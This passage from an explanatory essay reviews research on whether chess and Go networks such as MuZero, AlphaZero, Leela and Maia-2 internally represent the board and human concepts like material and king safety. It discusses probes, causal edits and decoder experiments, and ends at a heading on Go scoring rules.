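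### Long games and unusual openings

The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many of the networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point. Those trained to predict all legal moves were the most affected. They lasted longer against the strongest opponent, but most still failed eventually, even against a benign opponent that played the moves they predicted as most likely.

Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use an abstract board, since the rules for moving pieces are the same at move 160 as at move 140. A simpler possibility is that the input is faulty before the networks compute any board, because these transformers learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence and training never adjusted the vectors for later places. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the games with 24 LLaMA-type networks, which encode order differently, some could predict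 legal moves past move 150, although the LLaMA networks were even less sound overall.

Errors after unusual openings are harder to explain away. The original version of the strongest opponent had forced errors from the next-move Lichess network in about 39% of games. When games began with random legal moves instead of familiar openings, its success rate rose to 66.7% after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed nearly sound because its moves kept leading games towards positions like those in its training data.

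Training with a board probe may have helped here, although Balogh and Jelasity describe its effect as negligible. After 40 or 60 random moves, all five opponents were less successful against the Lichess network trained with the probe than against the one trained without it. After 60, for example, the opponent that moved at random forced errors in 34.3% of games with the probe and 49.5% without it. This is only one pair of networks, but it makes sense that an internal board would matter most in positions where familiar patterns no longer apply.

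### The last layer may be too late

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the positions their probes read have no causal role in most of the networks. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, possibly because the two studies looked at different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. After that layer, a transformer only has to convert its activations into probabilities, which takes little more than one linear step. Working out which moves a position allows takes more computation, so if a network uses its representation of the board, it must do so earlier. The board information that remains in the last layer may be left over from that earlier use.

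Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. Without an edit, 41.0% of its moves were legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer alone worked nearly as well as editing several layers together, while editing the last layer had almost no effect. Someone who had edited only the last layer would have concluded that the network did not use its representation of the board. Edits became less effective after the fifth layer, which suggests that the network had already used the position to choose moves by then.

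So the two sets of results are mostly compatible. Karvonen's network relied on a position in its middle layers, at least in ordinary games, and the position in the last layer probably had little influence. The games against Balogh and Jelasity's opponents show that such networks don't always both keep an accurate position and apply the rules to it correctly. Their experiments with the probe don't establish how much their networks relied on a position in earlier layers. Repeating those experiments with a probe in the middle layers would be the obvious way to find out. Testing other kinds of network would also help, since the GPT-2 and LLaMA types are both transformers.

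### Which parts of the state are hard to track

A network that predicts moves may track a position badly because its training does little to reward tracking, or because it can't track it. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, examined the second possibility by training networks to output the state itself after every move. The state has 75 parts: 64 squares, seven values for whose turn it is, castling rights and *en passant*, and four values that encode two counters. The counters track the turn number and how long it has been since a capture or pawn move. The state leaves out the history needed to detect repetitions.

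Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recent recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. All four were trained on about 10 million human games. At about 8 million parameters, the transformer got the whole state right after 74% of moves in new human games, compared with 97% to 99% for the recurrent networks. At the largest size, about 40 million parameters, all four were right at least 99.95% of the time.

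Random games were harder for the networks than human games. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the same lengths as the human games, the largest networks scored between 96.6% and 99.0%, and the transformer did slightly better than SLiCE. Scores were much lower on uncut random games, which last about 328 moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. The table shows how often the largest networks got each part of the state completely right.

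| Architecture | All 64 squares | Turn, castling and *en passant* | Both counters | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The networks tracked the placement of the pieces less accurately than castling rights and the other rule variables, partly because the rule variables are easy to track in long random games. The turn alternates, *en passant* depends mostly on the last move, and once both kings have moved, nobody can castle for the rest of the game. The high scores therefore don't show that the networks handle castling well in the positions where it matters. Walker and Lyons mention that tests aimed at castling and *en passant* could reveal further weaknesses.

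The counters distort the comparison in the other direction. Neither affects which moves are legal, and few human games reach high turn numbers. Without the counters, Gated DeltaNet rises from last place to second, with 87.4% of states correct, and the transformer falls to last with 81.1%.

All four architectures can therefore learn to track a chess position almost perfectly in games like the ones they trained on, and less reliably in long random games. This is modest evidence for convergence, because Walker and Lyons trained every network to output specified variables. The result doesn't show whether a recurrent network trained only to predict chess moves would also learn to track the position.

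## MuZero, an engine free to choose its own state

Tracking the positions of the pieces is obviously useful to a network that outputs the board or predicts the next move in a game record. It is less necessary for MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero plans by simulating sequences of moves, and after each move it only has to predict how well it is doing and what to play next. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a hidden state that doesn't have to match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it.

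If such a state still encodes the board, that is better evidence for a natural abstraction than finding the board encoded in a move predictor. But MuZero receives the current board as input, so finding it in the hidden state before lookahead begins would be unsurprising. The hidden states for future positions are more informative, because MuZero computes them without receiving those boards as input.

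### Three networks and one loss

MuZero has three networks:

- The representation network $h$ turns what the engine observes into a hidden state, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. In chess, the observations are the last 100 board positions. In Atari video games, they are the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a reward and the next hidden state, $(r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
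- The prediction network $f$ reads a policy and a value from a hidden state, $(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates the final result or the points still to come.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current board and then uses $g$ to build a tree of hypothetical moves. It uses the policy to decide which branches to explore, and the values and rewards to estimate how good they are. MuZero checks the rules only for the move it is about to play, so deeper in the tree the search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. The search produces an improved policy $\pi$, from which MuZero picks its move.

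For training, MuZero takes a position from one of its own earlier games, encodes it, and feeds the next five moves of that game into $g$ one at a time. At each step it compares its predictions with the search's policy $\pi$, the actual return $z$ and the actual reward $u$:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( E_{\text{policy}}^k + E_{\text{value}}^k + E_{\text{reward}}^k \right) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

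Each $E^k$ measures how far the prediction after $k$ moves is from its target, and the last term keeps the networks' weights $\theta$ small. No term compares the hidden state with the board. In board games, $z$ is the final result (1, 0 or −1), and the reward term is dropped because there are no rewards before the end. In Atari games, $u$ is the points scored at that step, and $z$ is the sum of the next ten rewards and an estimate of the rest.

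MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and slightly outplayed it at Go. But MuZero's design makes it easy to keep the board in its hidden state. In chess, that state is an 8-by-8 grid with 256 numbers for each square, which leaves plenty of room for details the engine doesn't need.

### What the engine could throw away

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can get wrong without affecting planning. Let $\pi$ now be any policy, and let $v$ be a function that gives every state a number. One step of planning computes

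$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right],$$

where $A$ is the move that the policy picks, $S'$ is the next state according to the model, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation always gives the same answer with either model.

Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on a7, and Black has only a king on e8. White can checkmate by moving the pawn to a8 and promoting it to either a queen or a rook. Suppose also that a faulty model predicts a queen even when White promotes to a rook. If $v$ is the expected result for White, both final positions have a value of 1, so planning with the faulty model still gives the right answer. The model has merged two different boards, even though a queen is conventionally worth nine points and a rook five.

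MuZero could safely merge these two positions because the game is over. If play continued, the queen could make diagonal moves that the rook couldn't, and the policy would have to reflect this. A perfect MuZero could merge two boards only if they had the same value and policy now and after every sequence of moves it might search. A network that predicts legal moves in Othello can treat all full boards alike, but a perfect MuZero would have to separate them into wins, losses and draws, though it could still ignore the winning margin.

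A model has less freedom when planning involves more functions and policies. A function that is 1 when there is a queen on a8 and 0 otherwise would expose the faulty model. Grimm and colleagues show that with as many independent functions as there are states, and as many independent policies as there are actions, only the true model is left. Similarly, in the 36-pixel game, an agent that might face any score had to remember the whole board. MuZero's model has an intermediate amount of freedom. Grimm and colleagues point out that MuZero predicts many quantities under many policies, which perhaps explains why it outperforms earlier programs of this type.

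Real engines only approximate value equivalence. Jinke He and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model evaluates policies poorly when they differ from those it was trained on. The search partly avoids this problem by favouring familiar moves, for which the model is more accurate.

### When predicting costs is enough to recover the state

In some systems, an engine like MuZero has to keep the whole state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for noisy linear systems whose cost depends on the square of the state. The learner sees only noisy observations and builds its hidden state by predicting total costs over several steps. With enough data, it recovers the best available estimate of the true state, though possibly encoded differently. The main condition is that every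 part of the state eventually affects the cost.

For example, let an object have position $p$ and speed $q$. At each step the new position is $(p+q)/2$, the new speed is $q/2$, and the cost is the square of the position. The first cost reveals nothing about the speed, but the total over two steps is

$$p^2 + \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2,$$

which depends on both. The learner therefore has to keep the speed. It could forget the object's colour, which never affects the cost.

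Chess isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But almost any piece on the board might affect the result, which is a good reason to expect an engine that predicts results to keep most of the position in its state.

A small experiment fits this expectation. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity, and the hidden state was four numbers. MuZero wasn't trained to reproduce the true state, but the hidden state largely preserved it, with some parts stretched and others compressed. States with similar values ended up close together, while states that looked similar but had very different values ended up far apart, because the car couldn't get directly from one to the other.

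No decoder influenced this result, but the task was easy because the engine received the state as input and had four numbers in which to store two.

De Vries and colleagues also encoded every state along a successful run, then encoded only the first state and had the dynamics network predict the rest from the same actions. The two paths should have coincided, but they occupied completely different regions of the hidden space, so the engine was using two codes for the same state. Tian and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change the costs, so the encoder and the dynamics network can settle on different rotations. A decoder that works on encoded states could therefore fail on predicted ones that contain the same information.

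### Redrawing the board from imagined moves

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested what information MuZero's hidden state retains in five games: Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) on a 15-by-15 board, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They added a fourth network, a decoder, which redraws the board or screen from the hidden state.

Before any look-ahead, the decoder drew the stones accurately in positions from late in training. It drew the Atari screens roughly right, but with errors such as blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and a missing ball in Breakout. In all five games, it was less accurate on positions from the earliest part of training, which no longer came up in the final engine's play.

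The decoder then drew positions that MuZero had predicted up to 20 moves ahead. The Go and Gomoku boards were accurate for a few moves but blurry by 20. Even so, when Guei and colleagues had MuZero predict whole board games from the first position, the decoded boards broadly followed the actual play. In the Atari games, the decoded images stayed close to the real ones for only about five steps, which is as far as MuZero predicts ahead in training. Small moving objects were reproduced least accurately, and the on-screen scores tended to blur in all three games.

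Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. The board-game figures below are Elo ratings, set so that the engine without a decoder has a rating of 1,000. The Atari figures are average game scores.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,088.74 | 1,000.00 |
| Gomoku | 1,048.96 | 1,000.00 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
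| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The gain in Go probably means little. When Guei and colleagues tried eight training settings that all included a decoder, the Go rating ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

### The decoder also trained the engine

The main problem with this evidence is that the decoder and the engine learned together. Their joint loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}},$$

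where the consistency term pulls imagined hidden states towards encoded ones. The decoder's errors could therefore change the hidden state as well as the decoder, which rewarded the engine for keeping whatever the decoder needed. The weight $\lambda_d$ was 1 in the board games and 25 in the Atari games. The unchanged playing strength doesn't remove this problem, because an engine with spare room can store a picture that it never uses.

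An earlier experiment suggests the effect is real. When *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a similar loss to MuZero, planning played much the same role, but the model matched the environment more closely.

Guei and colleagues' tests of different weights hint at what the engine would keep on its own. In Go, the decoded boards were clear even at a weight of 0.1, apart from a few misplaced stones around a ko, a situation in which the rules forbid an immediate recapture. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less, yet the best score of the eight settings, 384, came at a weight of 1. So an accurate Go board seems to need only a small weight, while an accurate Breakout screen needs a large one and doesn't improve play. But even a small weight can shape the hidden state over a long training run.

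A cleaner test would train an ordinary MuZero, freeze it, and only then fit a decoder. Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, did something close to this with the card game Skyjo, in which each player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face-down at first, and tries to get the lowest total. Haile froze a MuZero-type engine and fitted linear probes to its hidden states at 44,179 decisions. The probes were scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

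The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.748 for the number of face-down cards but only 0.477 for the total of the visible ones, although the engine had received every visible card as input. For the true difference between the players' scores, $R^2$ was −1.062, which is worse than guessing the average. That difference depends on hidden cards, so a poor result was likely. Haile then trained a version that also predicted the winner and the final ranking, and took into account which player it was evaluating. $R^2$ rose to 0.539 for the visible total and 0.845 for the number of face-down cards. The information the engine kept evidently depended on what it had to predict, as value equivalence suggests. The probes could have missed information encoded nonlinearly, though, and Haile didn't compare them with probes on an untrained network.

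*LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a model trained on video frames keeps information about the scene in its hidden state, even with no loss for reconstructing the frames. But unlike MuZero, that model doesn't learn from values or rewards, so we can't conclude from it what MuZero would keep.

The decoded Go boards therefore show that a strong engine's hidden state can encode the board position through several imagined moves, and the low decoder weights suggest that it does so fairly readily. They don't show that the engine uses this encoding to plan, because Guei and colleagues didn't edit it to see whether the chosen moves changed. The board could also be a minor part of the hidden state. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a network could output certain variables accurately while much of its activity varied in unrelated ways.

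### Why the blurred scores prove little

MuZero can still predict points when the Atari scores fade, because the digits on the screen show the points scored so far and MuZero predicts the points still to come. Suppose two Breakout screens have the same bricks, ball, paddle and remaining lives, but one shows 120 points and the other 150. The player can expect the same future points from either, so a value-equivalent model can merge them.

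MuZero doesn't need the digits to keep track of new points either, because the dynamics network outputs the reward for each imagined step separately. Anyone who wanted the score after $k$ imagined steps could calculate it from the current one:

$$\text{score}_{t+k} \approx \text{score}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r^i.$$

In Pong, the errors in these reward predictions rose sharply at regular intervals because the engine predicted points at the wrong times. These timing errors are separate from whether the digits are legible.

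The decoder also leaves out things that the engine almost certainly tracks. In Breakout, it failed to draw the ball even without look-ahead, yet the engine averaged 359 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues report scores of about 2 for random play and about 30 for a human tester. It would be hard to score as well as the engine did without tracking the ball. A likely explanation is that the ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the decoder's loss. The same could be true of the digits.

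MuZero's predictions of a game's outcome stayed accurate for longer than the board images decoded from its states. One Gomoku search continued after Black had won, to a simulated position where White also completed five in a row. The decoded board was blurry, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, Guei and colleagues found that the predicted result stayed accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end. MuZero's training encourages this directly by treating the end of a game as a state whose value never changes.

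## Material and other evaluation concepts in AlphaZero

The rules of chess don't mention material, king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Players came up with these concepts to judge who is doing better when a game is too complicated to calculate to the end. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, is a good place to look for them because it learned chess without seeing any human games. Like MuZero, it received the current board as input, so the open question was whether it would develop similar concepts.

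AlphaZero trains much as MuZero does, by playing against itself and learning to predict the moves its search chooses and the result of the game. Nothing in this process directly rewards keeping pieces or protecting the king.

### What the probes found

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on each of the network's 20 layers at many points in a million-step training run. Some of their labels came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers coded another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. The test positions came from human games.

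For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw input and the untrained network, and usually continued to do so until about 32,000 training steps. At later checkpoints, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation reached an $R^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth layer from 64,000 steps onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. A second training run gave similar results.

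McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's expected result from a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts to see which ones mattered for its evaluation. Material and space gained weight first, at about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility gained some after 8,000 steps and much more from 32,000. Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, ended with a weight near zero.

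The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who hadn't seen these results, compared games between versions of AlphaZero and described the concepts emerging in much the same order. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

### Where the probes failed

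The probes did worst on concepts about pawns, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be because of the method: the probes had to rely on only a small share of each layer's 16,384 activations, which makes it hard to read a concept that involves many pieces across the board.

Stockfish's overall threat score was also hard to read, even though probes for specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, did well. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. In the well-trained network, the probes for threats and imbalance did best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or recoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

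Probe results for material need careful interpretation because the network's input already lists the pieces. A probe can count either player's pieces at any layer, even before training. The difference between the two players' counts became readable only with training, and more so in deeper layers. This difference is a simple sum over information already in the input. Training gathered the difference into few enough activations for a sparse probe to find.

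### What the pieces are worth

*PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces the familiar values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen to the Modenese school of the eighteenth century. Later authors mostly made small changes. Alan Turing valued a bishop at 3.5, and estimates for the queen ranged from 9 to 10. They disagreed completely about the king, which Emanuel Lasker valued at 4 points and Bobby Fischer at infinity. Both values make sense, since the king is a modest fighting piece but losing it loses the game.

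Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated the values without using human opinions. They took 10,000 games that AlphaZero had played against itself at one second per move, and predicted the result of each from piece counts alone:

$$g_w = \tanh\left(w_0 + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q\right)$$

Here $d_N$ is the number of knights the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other differences are defined the same way. Tomašev and colleagues fit the weights to bring $g_w$ as close as possible to the actual results, so each weight measures a piece's effect on the expected result. They then divide all the weights by $w_P$ to express them in pawns.

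They also trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess, each with a small change to the rules. The table shows the values for ordinary chess and six of the variants.

| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
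| Pawns never advance two squares | 1 | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can step back | 1 | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can always advance two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can step sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A program that had never seen a human game produced nearly the traditional piece values. McGrath and colleagues got a similar result by predicting AlphaZero's own evaluation from piece counts. The values settled near the usual ones after about 128,000 training steps. This is better evidence about chess than about AlphaZero's internal workings. An extra rook usually helps, so any program that judges positions well would give roughly these weights, whether or not it adds up points.

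### The fact and the unit

Letting pawns step sideways makes them stronger, so the queen's value in the table, which is measured in pawns, falls by more than a third even though the queen moves exactly as before. If we use the queen as the unit instead, the pawn rises from 0.11 to 0.17, while the knight falls only from 0.32 to 0.30 and the bishop from 0.35 to 0.33. The rook falls further, from 0.59 to 0.51. Each set of numbers can be converted into the other, so nothing about chess makes the pawn the correct unit.

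The ratios are less arbitrary and, on the whole, vary with the rules. They changed a great deal when the rules made pawns more mobile, and only slightly when the rules removed castling. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, and one doesn't quite fit the pattern. Removing the pawn's double step should make pawns weaker, yet knights and bishops didn't become worth more pawns.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes this argument more precise. Suppose we split AlphaZero's games under one set of rules into two large batches. Either batch should give nearly the same piece values, so the values are approximately redundant. The rules and the trained program together mediate between the batches, because once we know the rules and the program, one batch adds no information about the other. The rules and the program therefore approximately determine the values. The values alone don't mediate,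 because the batches also share other features, such as the openings AlphaZero plays most often.

Piece values depend on the program playing the games as well as on the rules. Games between beginners who often leave their queens undefended might produce different values under the same rules. Perfect players wouldn't need piece values, because they would know whether each position was a win, a loss or a draw. Material is useful to players who are good but can't calculate everything, which so far includes every strong player and engine.

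It is also only an average over positions. Tang and colleagues define the value of a piece $x$ in a particular position $P$ as the change in Stockfish's evaluation $E$ when someone removes it:

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

Networks were trained to predict a piece's value in a given position, using more than 12 million examples from grandmaster games. The best network predicted a value of about 4.5 pawns for a black bishop on g7 in a position where White's pawns blocked its diagonal, and 9.5 in one where the diagonal was open. A network that received only the piece's type, colour and square had to give both bishops the same value. Its average error was 0.78 pawns, compared with 0.65 for the network that also received the whole board. A fixed value for each piece therefore leaves out a lot that a strong player needs.

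### Do these concepts affect the moves?

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) edited Leela Chess Zero to test whether king safety and threats affect its moves. Leela is an open-source engine that trains as AlphaZero does but uses a transformer. Before editing the network, they read off the move each layer would choose. In many puzzles, a middle layer had found the winning move but the network's final output was a different one. Of these puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved.

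They then measured how far each layer $\ell$ favoured moves that improve a Stockfish concept $c$:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Later layers put increasing probability on moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues edited a late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 92.4% of puzzles instead of 88.6%. The same edit recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 lost solutions. Edits in random directions helped much less.

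This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves was suppressing correct ones, but weaker evidence that Leela has an internal quantity like Stockfish's. Sandmann and colleagues found the direction for each edit by calculating which change in the activations would most affect the Stockfish score of the final moves, so an edit in that direction would make the play more or less cautious whatever variables the network uses internally. They also describe the Stockfish terms as proxies.

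### Concepts missing from human games

Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that people didn't have. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the continuation that the search preferred with continuations it had rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are a layer's activations $t$ moves into a preferred and a rejected line, the concept is the vector $v$ that solves

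$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The vector thus picks out something that is more present throughout the preferred line. Minimising the sum of its absolute values keeps it sparse. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, or a vector of zeros would satisfy it.)

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and testing that version on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Next they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept's vector from the main patterns in the network's activations, once using AlphaZero's games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

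Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
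| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. However, no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles as a control, so they may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that players at this level are less susceptible to such priming. The researchers did run this control with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned less from randomly chosen positions.

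If they did learn the concepts, the result supports one part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because very different learners could pick up the same concept from a few examples. It counts against another part, because people hadn't already formed the concept after centuries of chess. The test of novelty compares both sets of games using AlphaZero's activations, so it can't detect a human concept that AlphaZero lacks.

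One of the puzzles also helps distinguish using material from aiming at it. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking a pawn move to h6, then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen later for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six by the usual count. Without the pawn on h6, White would have been losing. A program that uses material as a rough guide to the result can make this trade, which a program that aimed at material would avoid.

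### Human concepts on shuffled boards

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six strategic concepts in a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes on ordinary positions labelled by experts, then tested them on 240 newly labelled positions from Chess960, which shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are useless. The table gives the accuracy of two kinds of linear probe.

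| Concept | Sparse vector, ordinary → Chess960 | Logistic regression, ordinary → Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% → 76.5% | 77.0% → 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% → 75.8% | 77.2% → 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% → 72.9% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% → 72.4% | 79.6% → 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% → 71.3% | 72.9% → 63.3% |
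| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% → 74.6% | 81.8% → 72.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their table shows drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, including those for a third kind of probe that did worse throughout. Part of each drop may come from the probe, which was trained on one set of positions and tested on another. Training probes only on Chess960 positions often gave even lower accuracy, which is unsurprising with 40 examples per concept and 1,024 activations to choose from.

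Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to usually 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's thinking becomes alien as it gets closer to a move. A more mundane explanation is that the later layers turn an evaluation into a move, which no longer requires keeping the concepts in a readable form. Karvonen's edits to the board representation similarly stopped working in the last layers.

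### Labels that people wrote

The main weakness of most of this evidence is that people chose the labels. A high score for "king safety" means a linear probe can recover Stockfish 8's formula for king safety, which its programmers could have written differently. McGrath and colleagues call their choice arbitrary, and note that the network might contain some other quantity that usually varies with the labelled one.

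In each of the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's advantage relative to Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search will look at the next few moves. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the capture. Stockfish's score therefore partly reflects how Stockfish divides the work between its formula and its search, and the probe's overestimates may have been closer to AlphaZero's real evaluation.

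When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into factors automatically, without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. Human concepts may therefore account for only part of what AlphaZero represents, however well the probes for them perform.

The engines also resemble each other. Leela copies AlphaZero's training method, and Lomasov's transformer learned to match another strong engine. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found similar results in a different game, Hex, and used behavioural tests to connect the concepts to play, but it also studied an AlphaZero-type program. A concept shared by all these programs could come from chess, their shared training to play well, or their similar designs.

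### A network that copies mistakes

Unlike AlphaZero, Maia-2 is a transformer trained to predict what a human player of a given rating would do, blunders included. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) probed it for 172 concepts, covering threats, king safety, control of squares and pawn structure. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed between the lowest and highest ratings.

Jiao and colleagues tested Maia-2 on more than a million positions where it predicted a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for the strongest. At ratings below 1200, it predicted the best move 14.4% of the time. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised this to 82.8%. Amplifying features related to the relevant concepts instead raised it from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. The activations already contained the information needed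 for a better move, but at low ratings it had less influence on the prediction.

The result extends the evidence to a network that isn't trained to win, and it clearly shows that a network can represent a concept without acting on it. It is limited evidence for convergence, because Maia-2 learned from human games, so human concepts should help it, and the labels again came from people. The stability across ratings is also partly due to Maia-2's design. It extracts features from the board before it uses the rating, so much of the same information would be available at every rating.

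A cleaner test would keep the pieces and change what the learner needs to predict or achieve. A network that predicts random legal moves has to track the position, but it doesn't much need king safety or the relative value of a rook and a bishop. If probes found these concepts as easily there as in AlphaZero, they would probably be picking up information available in any encoding of the board. Another good comparison would be losing chess, where players must capture whenever they can and win by getting rid of all their pieces. An engine trained on it should not need king safety, because the king is an ordinary piece, and it should value the other pieces very differently than in standard chess.

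## Who has won at Go under different scoring rules

The final point count decides the winner in Go, whereas chess piece values, like those estimated from AlphaZero's games, are only a guide to the result, because checkmate wins regardless of material. But Go associations count points differently, so the same finished game can have different winners under Japanese and Chinese rules. This makes it possible to separate a score from the facts of the game it is calculated from.

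The players take turns placing black and white stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross, and Black goes first. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play, and dead if its owner can't save it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

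Players rarely bother to capture dead groups. The game ends when both players pass, and they then agree which stones are dead and remove them.

### One finished game with two winners

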